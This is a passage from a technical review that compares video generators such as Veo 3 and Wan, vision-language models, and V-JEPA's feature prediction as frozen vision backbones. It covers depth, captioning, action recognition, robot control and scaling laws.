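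Veo 3's size is also unknown. Gen4U needs only one pass, and King and colleagues compare its efficiency to that of large conventional encoders, but nobody outside Google can check this. A linear readout of about 1 million parameters for 174 classes implies roughly 6,000 features per position, which suggests a large network, but the number of layers remains unknown. If Veo 3 is many times larger than V-JEPA, matching V-JEPA's accuracy shows that Veo 3's features contain the relevant information, but not that generating video is an efficient way to learn it.

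The dataset also tests only part of what "semantics" normally means. Its labels replace the names of objects with "something", as in "putting something into something", so a model can recognise the action without knowing whether the object is an apple or a phone. V-JEPA does well on it despite training without text. The earlier evidence for weak semantics came mainly from tests that involved naming objects and scenes, and King and colleagues report no results on ImageNet or Kinetics.

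### Depth and camera position

To test depth estimation, King and colleagues trained a readout on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes. Veo 3's best error was 0.075, compared with 0.084 for the 4DS baseline, and 95.2% of its estimates were within 25% of the true depth. King and colleagues believe this is the best result on ScanNet from a frozen video model. The best features again came from about 80% of the way through the network, with about 30% noise.

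The depth readout had about 23 million parameters, far more than the action readout. It also differed in type from the attention-based decoders that, according to Zhu and colleagues, the 4DS experiments used. Some of the 11% reduction in error may therefore come from the readout. Because the readout was trained on ScanNet itself, the score does not show how well the features transfer to other scenes, unlike GenCeption's results on real streets.

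Veo 3's features were less impressive at estimating camera pose, or how the camera moved between two frames. Their error was 1.10, about the same as the 1.08 of DINOv2, an image model that King and colleagues describe as a strong baseline. But in Vélez and colleagues' test on another dataset, DINOv2 was among the weakest models at this task, with an error of 2.31. Every video model they tested, including the small V-WALT, had less than half that error. A large video generator should therefore do better than match an image model.

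Veo 3 probably has precise information about camera movement, since it renders scenes so consistently from a moving viewpoint. The one-block readout may be too weak to extract this information, or the ScanNet clips may favour DINOv2.

### Describing scenes in words

Captioning tests whether the features identify objects well enough for a language model to name them. King and colleagues trained a small adapter to condense Veo 3's features into 32 tokens and placed these before the text input of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. On each dataset, they trained the adapter and slowly updated the language model. For comparison, they did the same with SigLIP and SigLIP 2, image encoders that learned by matching pictures to captions. The CIDEr score measures agreement with human-written captions and gives more weight to informative words.

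| Dataset (CIDEr, higher is better) | Veo 3, basic setup | Veo 3, best setup | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, photographs | 54.9 | 102.0 | 118.5 | 114.2 |
| VATEX, online videos | 44.8 | 56.7 | 66.0 | 58.4 |
| Something-Something V2, actions with named objects | 289.5 | 289.5 | 204.5 | 198.6 |

Veo 3 was far ahead on describing actions but behind on general descriptions of photographs and videos. Two changes nearly doubled its COCO score. Training on features from several noise levels, which gave the adapter more varied examples, raised it to 69.3, and doubling the input resolution raised it to 102.0. Many COCO captions mention small objects, so low resolution, rather than a lack of semantic information in the features, partly explains the low initial score.

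The language model could have learned the datasets' typical phrases and produced plausible captions from little visual information. King and colleagues therefore repeated the VATEX test with the language model frozen. Veo 3's best score fell only from 56.7 to 48.5, so the features contain much of what the captions describe. SigLIP still scored higher, at 64.5.

These results narrow but do not close the gap between geometry and semantics that Vélez and colleagues found. Veo 3 represents actions about as well as strong self-supervised video models and identifies enough objects to support a reasonable caption. It is still worse at naming what is in a picture than encoders trained to match images with language. Much of its ability to name things may also come from language, because Google used detailed captions from its Gemini models to improve Veo, as King and colleagues note.

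### Video generators against vision-language models

SigLIP is only an image encoder. In *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared video generators with complete vision-language models. They froze eight generators, including three versions each of Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX, and ten vision-language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and InternVL families.

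From the generators, they took activations during one denoising pass with an empty caption. From the vision-language models, they took the activations that represent the image inside the language model's layers. The same type of readout then processed both. It is a small transformer that alternates between attention within each frame and attention across frames, with a different output head for each of three tasks:

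- Semantic tagging asks which of 20 kinds of object appear in a video of an indoor scene. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high if the model ranks videos that contain an object above those that do not.
- Instance grouping asks which pixels in different views belong to the same object. The readout gives every pixel a list of numbers, a program clusters them, and the score is the overlap between each true object and its best-matching cluster.
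- 3D geometry asks for depth, the 3D position of each pixel and the camera's movement. The camera score (AUC@30) summarises how often the predicted pose is accurate, for error limits up to 30 degrees.

| Model | Tagging (mAP) | Grouping (mIoU) | Depth (AbsRel, lower is better) | Camera (AUC@30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 video generators | 69.9 | 13.2 | 0.072 | 0.527 |
| Average of 10 vision-language models | 92.1 | 22.7 | 0.113 | 0.330 |
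| Wan 2.1, 1.3B | 68.0 | 16.4 | 0.065 | 0.501 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 80.0 | 19.0 | 0.044 | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 93.6 | 25.5 | 0.096 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 91.1 | 24.3 | 0.091 | 0.424 |
| Wan 2.1 14B and Qwen3-VL 8B combined | 92.3 | 23.7 | 0.042 | 0.615 |

Every vision-language model beat every generator at tagging and grouping, even though the largest generator had 14 billion parameters and the smallest vision-language model had 1 billion. The generators were all better than any vision-language model at recovering camera movement. Wan was also clearly better than any vision-language model at estimating depth, but the two 5-billion-parameter versions of CogVideoX had depth errors of 0.090 and 0.091, about the same as Qwen3-VL 8B. The advantage in depth therefore depends more on the particular generator than on video generation in general.

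The result for grouping is the most surprising, because a generator has to keep each object intact as the camera moves, so its features might be expected to show which pixels belong together. Shen and colleagues suggest that the task depends on recognising what counts as an object, which language encourages. Neither family did well, and the best model grouped only about 14% of objects successfully in every view.

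The image-to-video version of Wan also scored much lower on tagging than the text-to-video version of the same size (69.5 against 80.0), though their depth and camera scores were almost the same. This may be because a model given a starting image can copy objects from it and relies less on connecting them with words. That would fit the idea that captions supply much of a generator's semantic knowledge, but the two versions may differ in other ways.

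Some details of the experiment favour the generators in geometry. The generators processed 76 consecutive frames, whereas the vision-language models received 20 frames from the same stretch of video. The depth and camera labels came from VGGT, an earlier geometry network, so the scores measure agreement with VGGT rather than with physical measurements. The readout can also do a fair amount of the computation itself. To test whether this affected the results, Shen and colleagues varied the readout's depth from one layer to six. The ranking of four representative models stayed the same for both grouping and geometry.

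The comparison shows that the two families have different strengths, but it doesn't show that generation is the best source of geometric features, because it includes no self-supervised model such as DINOv3 or V-JEPA.

### Combining the two

Shen and colleagues then combined the features of Wan 2.1 14B and Qwen3-VL 8B. They matched the number of time steps, normalised each model's features separately, concatenated them and trained the usual readout on the result. The combined features matched or slightly exceeded the better of the two models on tagging, depth and camera movement, and came within a point of Qwen3-VL on grouping.

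Combining the two models makes up for each one's weakness but adds little to its strength. Depth error fell only from Wan's 0.044 to 0.042, and the tagging score rose about one point above Qwen3-VL's. The two models seem to hold complementary information that a readout can use without conflict. But the combination is not very practical as a backbone, because it has to run both networks, which have about 22 billion parameters in total.

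### Language as the general interface to vision

These results can also support the rival view that vision-language models are already the general backbone for vision. People ask most visual questions in words and want answers in words, such as whether a tap is still running, which form lacks a signature or why a machine has stopped. They rarely want a map of surface normals. A vision-language model can accept each of these questions without a new output head, a colour code or labelled examples. GenCeption has not shown this flexibility.

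On this view, precise geometry is a specialised task that a language-based system can delegate. AgentRVOS delegated segmentation and outscored GenCeption on MeViS. Vision-language models' weakness in geometry may also be temporary. Qwen3-VL, which had explicit spatial and 3D training, was the best of the models of this kind that Shen and colleagues tested at depth and camera movement.

The evidence from standard vision tasks is less favourable. Vision-language models did poorly when they had to state depths in SpatialArena, where the best had an error of 23%. Shen and colleagues' readout had an error of 9.1% using Qwen3-VL's frozen features. The tests used different videos and labels, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that vision-language models contain more geometric information than they can express in words. Text is a poor format for depth maps, since a single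 frame at GenCeption's resolution has about 400,000 depth values.

Movement is a second weakness, at least for image encoders trained on captions. *V-JEPA 2* reports that, with a frozen network and a four-block readout, SigLIP 2 scores only 49.9% and Meta's Perception Encoder only 55.4% on Something-Something V2, though both classify about 88% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Captions usually name the objects in a scene but don't describe exactly how they move, so training mainly on captions does little to make a model represent movement.

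A vision backbone also doesn't have to learn language from the start to be used for answering in words. King and colleagues obtained captions from Veo 3 by attaching a language model to its frozen features. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report 83.1% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, for V-JEPA 2.1, whose own pretraining uses no text. Needing answers in words is therefore a good reason to include a language model in the system, but a weaker reason to take the visual features from a vision-language model.

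A single network could also learn both objectives. King and colleagues cite Transfusion, which predicts text tokens and generates images by diffusion within one model, so that each kind of training can support the other. They note that most work so far has shown understanding improving generation, while the evidence that generation improves understanding comes mainly from low-level geometry. To test this second effect directly, researchers would have to train the same network on language and vision with and without a video generation objective, then compare the frozen features on object names and geometry.

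## Video generation compared with V-JEPA's feature prediction

Frozen V-JEPA models recognise actions about as well as Veo 3, or better, although they never learned to generate video. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the V-JEPA papers, argues that training models to generate frames is a mistake. If he is right, GenCeption succeeded because its generator was large and well trained, and the same effort would have achieved more with a different objective.

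### LeCun's case against generating pixels

The argument starts from the fact that much of a video is unpredictable. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. A model that generates the next frames has to put each leaf somewhere, so it spends capacity on details it cannot predict and the driver does not need.

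A model trained to predict pixels is penalized for detail it cannot predict. Suppose a leaf covers a pixel half the time, unpredictably, and the pixel's value is 1 with the leaf and 0 without. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, a grey blur, and its average squared error stays at 0.25 however much the model learns. A feature that represents "foliage" has the same value in both cases, so a model can predict it perfectly. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts features of this kind, and its encoder can drop information that is hard to predict.

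In lecture slides, LeCun (2025) added that a good model must allow for several possible futures, and that computing probabilities over something as complex as video is intractable. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) grouped diffusion models with other architectures that "must predict every detail in the data", excluded video generators from his definition of a world model, and advised researchers to abandon generative models. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company, AMI Labs, is developing JEPA-based systems and has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026).

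The slides say that generative prediction "does not work" for images and video, and illustrate this with blurry predictions from 2016. This is out of date as a claim about picture quality, because diffusion models avoid the blur by generating in many steps. The objection that generative prediction is wasteful is harder to dismiss, because a model that generates sharp, plausible leaves is still predicting detail that a driver doesn't need.

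That criticism is mainly about planning. When OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a step towards simulating the world, LeCun objected to "modeling the world for action by generating pixels", as The Decoder reported. A robot that compares hundreds of possible movements would have to generate a video of each one, whereas a perception backbone never has to do this.

The developer of a general-purpose backbone does not know in advance which details later perception tasks will need. A driver can ignore a tree's leaves, but a film editor who wants to separate the tree from the sky cannot.

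### How V-JEPA learns

The original V-JEPA learned from about 2 million public videos without captions or labels. Its standard input was a clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, divided into tokens that each cover a 16-by-16-pixel patch over two frames, or 1,568 tokens in all. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* describes the training as follows:

1. A program hides large blocks of the picture, about 90% of the tokens on average. The blocks stay in the same place throughout the clip, so the model cannot simply copy the missing part from a neighbouring frame.
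2. The encoder processes the remaining tokens, about 160 of them.
3. A smaller transformer, the predictor, receives the encoder's output and a placeholder for each hidden token that gives only its position. It predicts the features of the hidden tokens.
4. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and supplies the features that the predictor should have produced.

The loss is the average absolute difference between the two sets of features:

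L = (1/|M|) Σ_(i∈M) |P(E(x), Δ)_i − Ē(y)_i|

Here M is the set of hidden tokens, x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip and Δ gives the hidden positions. E is the encoder, P the predictor and Ē the target encoder.

The encoder could minimize this loss by giving every video the same features, which the predictor could match perfectly without learning anything. To prevent this, V-JEPA's developers set the target encoder's weights to a slowly updated average of the main encoder's past weights, rather than training them directly. The targets therefore cannot quickly shift to suit the predictions. They hypothesize that the predictor then stays close to the best possible one, and the main encoder can reduce the error only by capturing more information about the video.

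### Pixels against features under equal conditions

The same paper directly tests LeCun's claim. It compares a network trained to predict the hidden pixels with one trained to predict features, using the same architecture, videos, masks and number of steps for both.

| Test (accuracy) | Predicting pixels | Predicting features |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400, frozen | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Something-Something V2, frozen | 66.0% | 66.2% |
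| ImageNet, frozen | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Kinetics-400, fine-tuned | 85.4% | 85.6% |

Feature prediction did better than pixel prediction in every comparison, but only one difference was large. The advantage was greatest on Kinetics, where the objects and setting often reveal the action, and almost zero on Something-Something V2, where the movement matters. Fine-tuning nearly removed the advantage on Kinetics. Predicting pixels therefore seems mainly to make meaning harder to read from a frozen network, and does less to prevent the network from learning it. The comparison included no dense tasks. Its pixel model was a masked autoencoder that filled in the gaps in one step, so the results may not apply to diffusion.

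*InternVideo-Next*, a CVPR 2026 paper, offers an explanation for why reconstruction can harm semantics. A typical masked autoencoder uses a very simple decoder to turn predicted features into pixels, so the features must stay close to pixel form, which conflicts with representing what things are. *InternVideo-Next* uses a diffusion decoder instead, which can work out the fine detail itself, so the features can be more abstract. The paper also criticises feature prediction as prone to shortcuts, and its second training stage predicts features that the first stage has already fixed. On this account, the problem is how directly the features must produce pixels, and a generative decoder can be part of the solution.

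### What V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 added

V-JEPA 2 (2025) mainly increased the scale, to more than a million hours of video and a billion parameters. It also applied feature prediction to robotics. Its developers trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how an action would change the features of a scene. Given a picture of the goal, the system searches for actions whose predicted result resembles it. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the system could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories where the developers had collected no data. The encoder and a language model together scored 84.0 on the video questions of PerceptionTest.

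V-JEPA 2 was much weaker on dense tasks. Mur-Labadia and colleagues found that its feature maps were noisy and that a linear readout could extract little local information from them. They traced this to the loss, which applied only to hidden tokens. Because the loss did not require a visible token to encode its own patch, the network could use that token to collect information about the whole scene.

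V-JEPA 2.1 also applies the loss to visible tokens. The table shows the results as Mur-Labadia and colleagues added this and other changes one after another. Depth error is given as root-mean-square error (RMSE), which penalises large errors more than AbsRel does.

| Version | ImageNet | Something-Something V2 | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth, NYUv2 (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
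| V-JEPA 2, 300 million parameters | 82.2% | 72.8% | 22.2 | 0.682 |
| Loss on visible tokens | 72.6% | 62.5% | 33.8 | 0.474 |
| Loss at several layers | 80.8% | 72.1% | 38.6 | 0.463 |
| 142 million images instead of 1 million, separate input layers for images and video | 81.6% | 72.6% | 41.4 | 0.415 |
| 2 billion parameters | 84.8% | 76.1% | 47.1 | 0.365 |
| Final training at higher resolution | 85.5% | 77.7% | 47.9 | 0.307 |

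The change in the loss improved both depth and segmentation, but it lowered scores on both recognition tests by about 10 points. Applying the loss at several layers recovered most of those points. The final model matches the image model DINOv3 on depth (0.307 against 0.309) but trails it on segmentation (47.9 against 54.8). In tests on real robot arms, its success rate for grasping was 20% higher than V-JEPA 2's.

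These results complicate LeCun's argument because they show that predicting features does not by itself ensure that a model keeps the right details. V-JEPA 2 lost local details that depth estimation needs, or at least made them hard to recover, and its developers had to change the objective to keep them. But the new objective did not require generating pixels, so weak geometry is not an inherent flaw of feature prediction.

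### The comparison in the GenCeption paper

Wang and colleagues compared Wan with V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2, a masked autoencoder, by fine-tuning each to estimate depth on the same 7,500 rendered videos of people.

| Pretrained model | Parameters | Sintel (AbsRel) | KITTI (AbsRel) | ETH3D (AbsRel) | Average AbsRel | Average delta-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6B | 0.422 | 0.226 | 0.196 | 0.281 | 52.2% |
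| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6B | 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.175 | 62.0% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1B | 0.260 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 66.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3B | 0.201 | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.122 | 85.8% |

Wan's average error is 57% lower than V-JEPA's and 21% lower than the larger VideoMAE V2's. On KITTI, Wan and the larger VideoMAE V2 have nearly the same average error, but Wan's predictions are within 25% of the true depth for 89.2% of pixels, compared with 70.2% for VideoMAE V2.

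Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the diffusion objective itself is essential, "rather than just the dataset or model scale". Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the models differ in much more than their objectives:

- Wan has about twice as many parameters as V-JEPA. Size matters here, since VideoMAE V2's error fell by 12% between 0.6 and 1 billion parameters.
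- Wan's developers pretrained it on billions of images and videos, using far more computation than V-JEPA's 2 million videos required.
- Wan learned from detailed captions. The other two models had no text.
- Wang and colleagues designed their depth format to fit Wan's trained decoder. The encoders need new output layers, which the paper does not describe and which must learn their job from the 7,500 videos.

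The V-JEPA in the table also dates from 2024. Wang and colleagues say they used the largest available version, but that is true only of the original release. V-JEPA 2 had been out since June 2025 and V-JEPA 2.1 since March 2026. Depth was a known weakness of the earlier models, and V-JEPA 2.1 cut the depth error by 52% compared with the largest V-JEPA 2. The same proportional reduction would lower V-JEPA's 0.281 to about 0.13, close to Wan's 0.122. This is only a rough illustration, because the 52% comes from a linear readout on frozen features and a different error measure, and fine-tuning may already have reduced the weakness.

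VideoMAE V2 and V-JEPA allow a somewhat closer comparison because both have 0.6 billion parameters. VideoMAE V2 has a 38% lower error, though it was not trained on text and cannot generate video from a description. Some of Wan's lead over V-JEPA may therefore come from learning to reproduce pixels, with or without diffusion, which requires a network to keep track of where things are. Only Wan's smaller lead over VideoMAE V2 might be due to diffusion, and differences in size, data and captions could explain that too.

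A fair test would train the same transformer three times, once each with diffusion, masked-pixel prediction and the feature prediction of V-JEPA 2.1. All three versions would be trained on the same videos, at the same resolution and with the same amount of computation. Either all or none would be trained with captions, since V-JEPA could also learn from text with an added objective. The researchers would then attach identical new readouts to all three models and measure frozen and fine-tuned performance on geometry, recognition and movement. They could test Wan's own decoder separately, because a ready-made decoder helps users even if it reveals nothing about the features. The experiment is feasible at a modest size, since Vélez and colleagues' comparison of image and video generation needed only 284 million parameters.

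### Damaged video and reversed time

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) tested whether feature prediction produces more robust features. It compared frozen versions of V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE V2 and VideoPrism, a Google model that learned partly from video captions. Each encoder had about 300 million parameters and used the same kind of readout. The comparison included no video generator.

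The V-JEPA models were more accurate on clean video and lost less accuracy when the researchers damaged it. With half of the patches blanked out, V-JEPA 2.1 recognised 61.1% of kitchen activities filmed from the cook's viewpoint, compared with 8.8% for VideoMAE V2 and 4.2% for VideoPrism. The difference was smaller under blur, snow, noise and similar corruptions, where V-JEPA 2.1 kept 87% of its original accuracy and VideoMAE V2 kept 81%.

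Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA misses fine detail because it never reproduces pixels, as LeCun's critics might expect. They compared it with VideoMAE V2 on 22 kinds of pretended action, such as pretending to pick something up, where the main clue can be that the fingers never touch the object. V-JEPA did better on nearly every one, and its margin was larger on the actions where recognition depended on such contact.

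The researchers also played videos backwards. A model that represents the direction of time should then change its answer from "pushing from left to right" to an opposite action. They scored each model by multiplying the share of changed answers that were an opposite action by how far the features had moved. V-JEPA's score was 2.4 times VideoMAE V2's and 9 times VideoPrism's. They attribute this to V-JEPA learning to predict hidden future patches from earlier ones. But the original V-JEPA showed the effect just as strongly, even though its training hides the same region in every frame, so the cause is still unclear.

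In the last experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues gave each encoder the same small action predictor and used it to control a simulated robot arm.

| Encoder | Actions recognised, Something-Something V2 | Robot success, clean video | Robot success, damaged video | Robot success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8% | 98.3% | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1% | 96.7% | 22.2% | 85.0% |
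| VideoMAE V2 | 51.8% | 35.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | 29.9% | 31.7% | 6.7% | 12.5% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment covered only two training tasks and one new task, and the planner followed intermediate pictures from an expert's solution. Closing a door was also easier than it looked, since with V-JEPA 2's features and clean video, the arm succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts with an untrained action predictor and 28 of 30 with a trained one.

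More training data does not explain V-JEPA's lead. The original V-JEPA was trained on about one-eleventh as many clips as V-JEPA 2 and scored practically the same on Something-Something V2, at 70.3%. However, the models also differed in resolution, clip length and the content of their training videos. VideoPrism's 29.9% also calls for caution, because the researchers could check only V-JEPA's score against a published one.

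### Which features reveal a robot's actions

The second study weakens the case for feature prediction but strengthens the case for video. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a small network could infer a robot's movement from the features of its camera images. The score, R², is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. They scored the frozen features, then fine-tuned the encoders to infer the action between two successive images and scored the features again.

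| Model | Frozen (R²) | Fine-tuned (R²) | Fine-tuned, noisy images (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, 304M | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 87M | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| VideoMAE, 304M | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Small pixel-diffusion model, 91M | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Web-DINO, an image model | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Cosmos-1, an image autoencoder | −0.36 | −0.29 | −0.86 |

Before fine-tuning, the two V-JEPA models had no advantage over the models that learned from pixels. After fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 scored 0.09 higher than VideoMAE, but the gap shrank to 0.03 (0.863 against 0.829) in a more carefully matched experiment. Both models scored far higher than the image models. Yeom and colleagues also found that actions were among the hardest to recover from the models that reproduced images most faithfully. This supports LeCun's view that image quality doesn't reliably indicate useful features,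 though the models also differed in data and design.

The results for noisy images are hard to reconcile with a general claim that feature prediction is robust. V-JEPA 2 held up well after fine-tuning, but the smaller V-JEPA 2.1 dropped to almost zero, and the frozen V-JEPA 2 fell to −1.18. The diffusion model did not deteriorate, but it had the advantage of training on the same robot benchmark, and diffusion models are also trained on noisy inputs throughout.

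These scores come from only four test tasks. Over all 26, the frozen V-JEPA 2 scored −0.006 and VideoMAE −0.186, so neither beat guessing the average. High scores also did not guarantee better control. When Yeom and colleagues used fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 features as an additional training target for a robot policy, its overall success rate under changed conditions was 67.5%, compared with 68.7% without that target.

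### Adding V-JEPA to a robot policy

Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026) had more success in *JEPA-VLA* by giving V-JEPA 2's features as an input to vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. With a basic model trained on a tenth of the usual data, the success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 61.7% to 69.1%. With a stronger model, OpenVLA-OFT, it rose from 90.3% to 96.4%. However, OpenVLA-OFT's developers had reported 95.4% without V-JEPA, using a larger training batch, so the gain over the best known baseline is only 1 percentage point.

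Replacing V-JEPA 2 with other encoders isolates its contribution better. On the longest tasks, the basic model succeeded 25.8% of the time. Adding SigLIP raised this to 33.6%, and adding V-JEPA 2 raised it to 41.0%. The paper lists two results for DINOv2, 26.0% and 31.2%.

Miao and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2's features revealed the positions of the robot and the relevant objects better than DINOv2's and SigLIP's features did, but revealed the lighting and background less well. This is the selective forgetting that LeCun predicts. It helps a robot that has to work under different lighting, but an editor who wants to relight a scene would need the lost information.

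Both alternatives in this test were image encoders, so the gain could come from learning from video in general. Yeom and colleagues mention another robotics study, V-JEPA Policy, which found that V-JEPA's features were stronger than reconstructive ones when both were used in the same design. None of the three robotics comparisons described here includes a large video generator such as Wan or Veo, so they show that V-JEPA is a good choice among encoders, but not whether a generator's features would do better.

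### The reply from the generative side

LeCun's objection that a generative model must predict every detail applies only partly to diffusion, because the network trains at many noise levels. At a noise level of t = 0.6, for example, each value in the latent is 0.4 times the clean value plus 0.6 times random noise. This noise hides a leaf at a single position. Averaging over 100 neighbouring positions shrinks independent noise from 0.6 to 0.06 but keeps anything the positions have in common at 0.4, so the tree remains visible. The network can at best place the tree correctly and predict an average for the leaves, which is close to what LeCun wants a model to do.

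At low noise levels, the same network has to restore the leaves. Diffusion training therefore teaches it both coarse structure and fine detail, and the user can choose between them afterwards by adding more or less noise, as King and colleagues did with Veo 3. But the network still uses some of its capacity for texture, so this is a better reply to the objection that generators cannot learn abstract features than to the objection that they learn them inefficiently.

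A generator also accepts text instructions. Wang and colleagues point out that V-JEPA and VideoMAE often need separate training for each task, whereas GenCeption selects the task with a text prompt. Much of this convenience comes from pretraining with captions, and it could be added to an encoder, but V-JEPA 2 has no built-in way to connect a phrase with a region of the picture.

Finally, people can view a video generator's output directly. Its decoder can display a mask or depth map without a new output network, and a user can see at once if a predicted cup fails to fall. V-JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers that someone must interpret with a trained readout or test through a robot's behaviour. Leaving out the pictures saves computation for a robot that plans many movements per second, but in depth, segmentation and the other dense tasks on which GenCeption does well, the desired output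 is itself an image.

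## Does generative pretraining scale in vision as it does in language?

A video generator could be a better long-term choice than V-JEPA if its features improve predictably as developers spend more on it, even if V-JEPA's features are just as good today. Language models improved this way, and Wang and colleagues list scale among their requirements for a general training objective.

The claim that generative pretraining scales in vision as it does in language has two parts. First, training generative models with more data, parameters and computation must predictably lower the generative loss, which is the error a model makes in predicting held-out images or video. Second, this improvement must carry over to tasks such as estimating depth or recognising actions.

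In language, pretraining loss and task performance are closely linked, because answering a question is a case of predicting text. A model that gives the correct answer a higher probability also has a lower loss on that answer. A video generator's loss measures how well it restores clips from noise, and very few clips contain a depth map. The loss could fall steadily without improving depth estimation, so improvements in loss and in task performance need separate evidence.

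### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that one form worked for images, video, mathematics problems and pictures with captions:

L(x) = L_∞ + (x_0 / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the training compute or the amount of data, and x_0 and α are fitted constants. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the data is partly random, like the leaves in LeCun's example. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as x grows.

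For video, the fit for a model with N parameters was

L(N) = 1.01 + (37,000 / N)^0.24

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.45 | 1.46 |
| 10 million | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| 100 million | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 0.09 | 1.10 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters removes 42% of the remaining reducible loss, so the total loss falls by less each time. These gains are predictable, but halving the reducible loss takes about 18 times as many parameters or, by a separate fit, about 140 times as much compute.

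Henighan and colleagues could not estimate an irreducible loss for language, even from the largest models of the time, so the language exponent is not directly comparable with the video exponent. Their video models were also very different from Wan. These models predicted compressed video one token at a time, in sequences of 16 frames at 64 by 64 pixels, and learned from only about 100 hours of video.

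### Predicting the loss of a video generator

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, studied the type of network that Wan uses. They fitted a formula for loss to four models of 17 to 260 million parameters, each trained on up to 12 billion tokens. The formula predicted the loss of a 1.07-billion-parameter model to within 0.03%. For a 0.72-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, more than ten times the data used in the fit, the prediction was off by 0.15%.

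This accuracy depended on choosing a suitable learning rate and batch size for every run. Yin and colleagues found that video diffusion models are more sensitive to these settings than language models are. When every run used the same poorly chosen settings, two methods of estimating how fast the best model size grows disagreed by 30%, compared with 4% after tuning.

Loss also falls with size in other kinds of video generator. *Genie* (2024), which presents a model that generates playable environments, reports that final training loss fell with each increase in model size from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The first half of the claim is therefore well supported, although Yin and colleagues worked with small models at low resolution and caution that larger models may need a new fit.

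Researchers agree less about how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and data. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained single networks from scratch on both text and visual data and measured the best division for each type of data. The table uses the published exponents to show how much a developer should increase parameters and data when given ten times the compute.

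| Fit | Increase in parameters | Approximate increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, video | 5.1 times | 1.9 times |
| Yin and colleagues, video | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Tong and colleagues, images | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, language | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |

Both recent studies favour data over parameters for vision. Yin and colleagues found that poorly chosen settings make the best model size look larger than it is, which may explain part of the difference from the 2020 result.

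The amount of data needed also grows faster for vision than for language as models get larger. In Tong and colleagues' fit, the ideal ratio of visual data to text rises 14-fold as a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. A developer who copied a large language model's ratio of data to parameters would therefore train the visual part on too little data. The mismatch is smaller in mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

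### From lower loss to better vision

OpenAI's image GPT (2020) was an early attempt to apply the pretraining method of language models directly to images. It predicted the pixels of a small image one at a time, and OpenAI then tested its features on classification. Henighan and colleagues used a nearly identical design to measure how classification performance changes with model size. They replaced each image generator's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images.

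The classification error fell along a power law as the generators grew, even at sizes where the generative loss had almost levelled off. Pretraining helped large models a great deal but small ones hardly at all. Without it, large networks trained only on the labelled images overfitted. Henighan and colleagues concluded that the last small improvements in generative loss can contain much of the information about what an image shows. This is good evidence for the second half of the claim, but it comes from one task and tiny images.

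Later work extended this approach to sequences of images and to video. *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (2023) describes the Large Vision Model, UniVid's baseline. Its versions ranged from 300 million to 3 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 420 billion tokens, which represent 1.64 billion images. Some of the sequences contained annotations as well as photographs, so the training loss partly measured performance on vision tasks. The model is therefore a poor test of whether generative training alone transfers to those tasks.

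*ARVideo* (2024) presents a network that predicts clusters of video patches in order. The network reached 70.9% on the action dataset Something-Something V2, 16.6 points above an image GPT baseline, but the gain came from a better method rather than greater scale. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) describes a larger effort, with three encoder sizes and 2.4 million hours of video. All the encoders trained for the same number of steps, so comparing them can show the effect of size but not of longer training.

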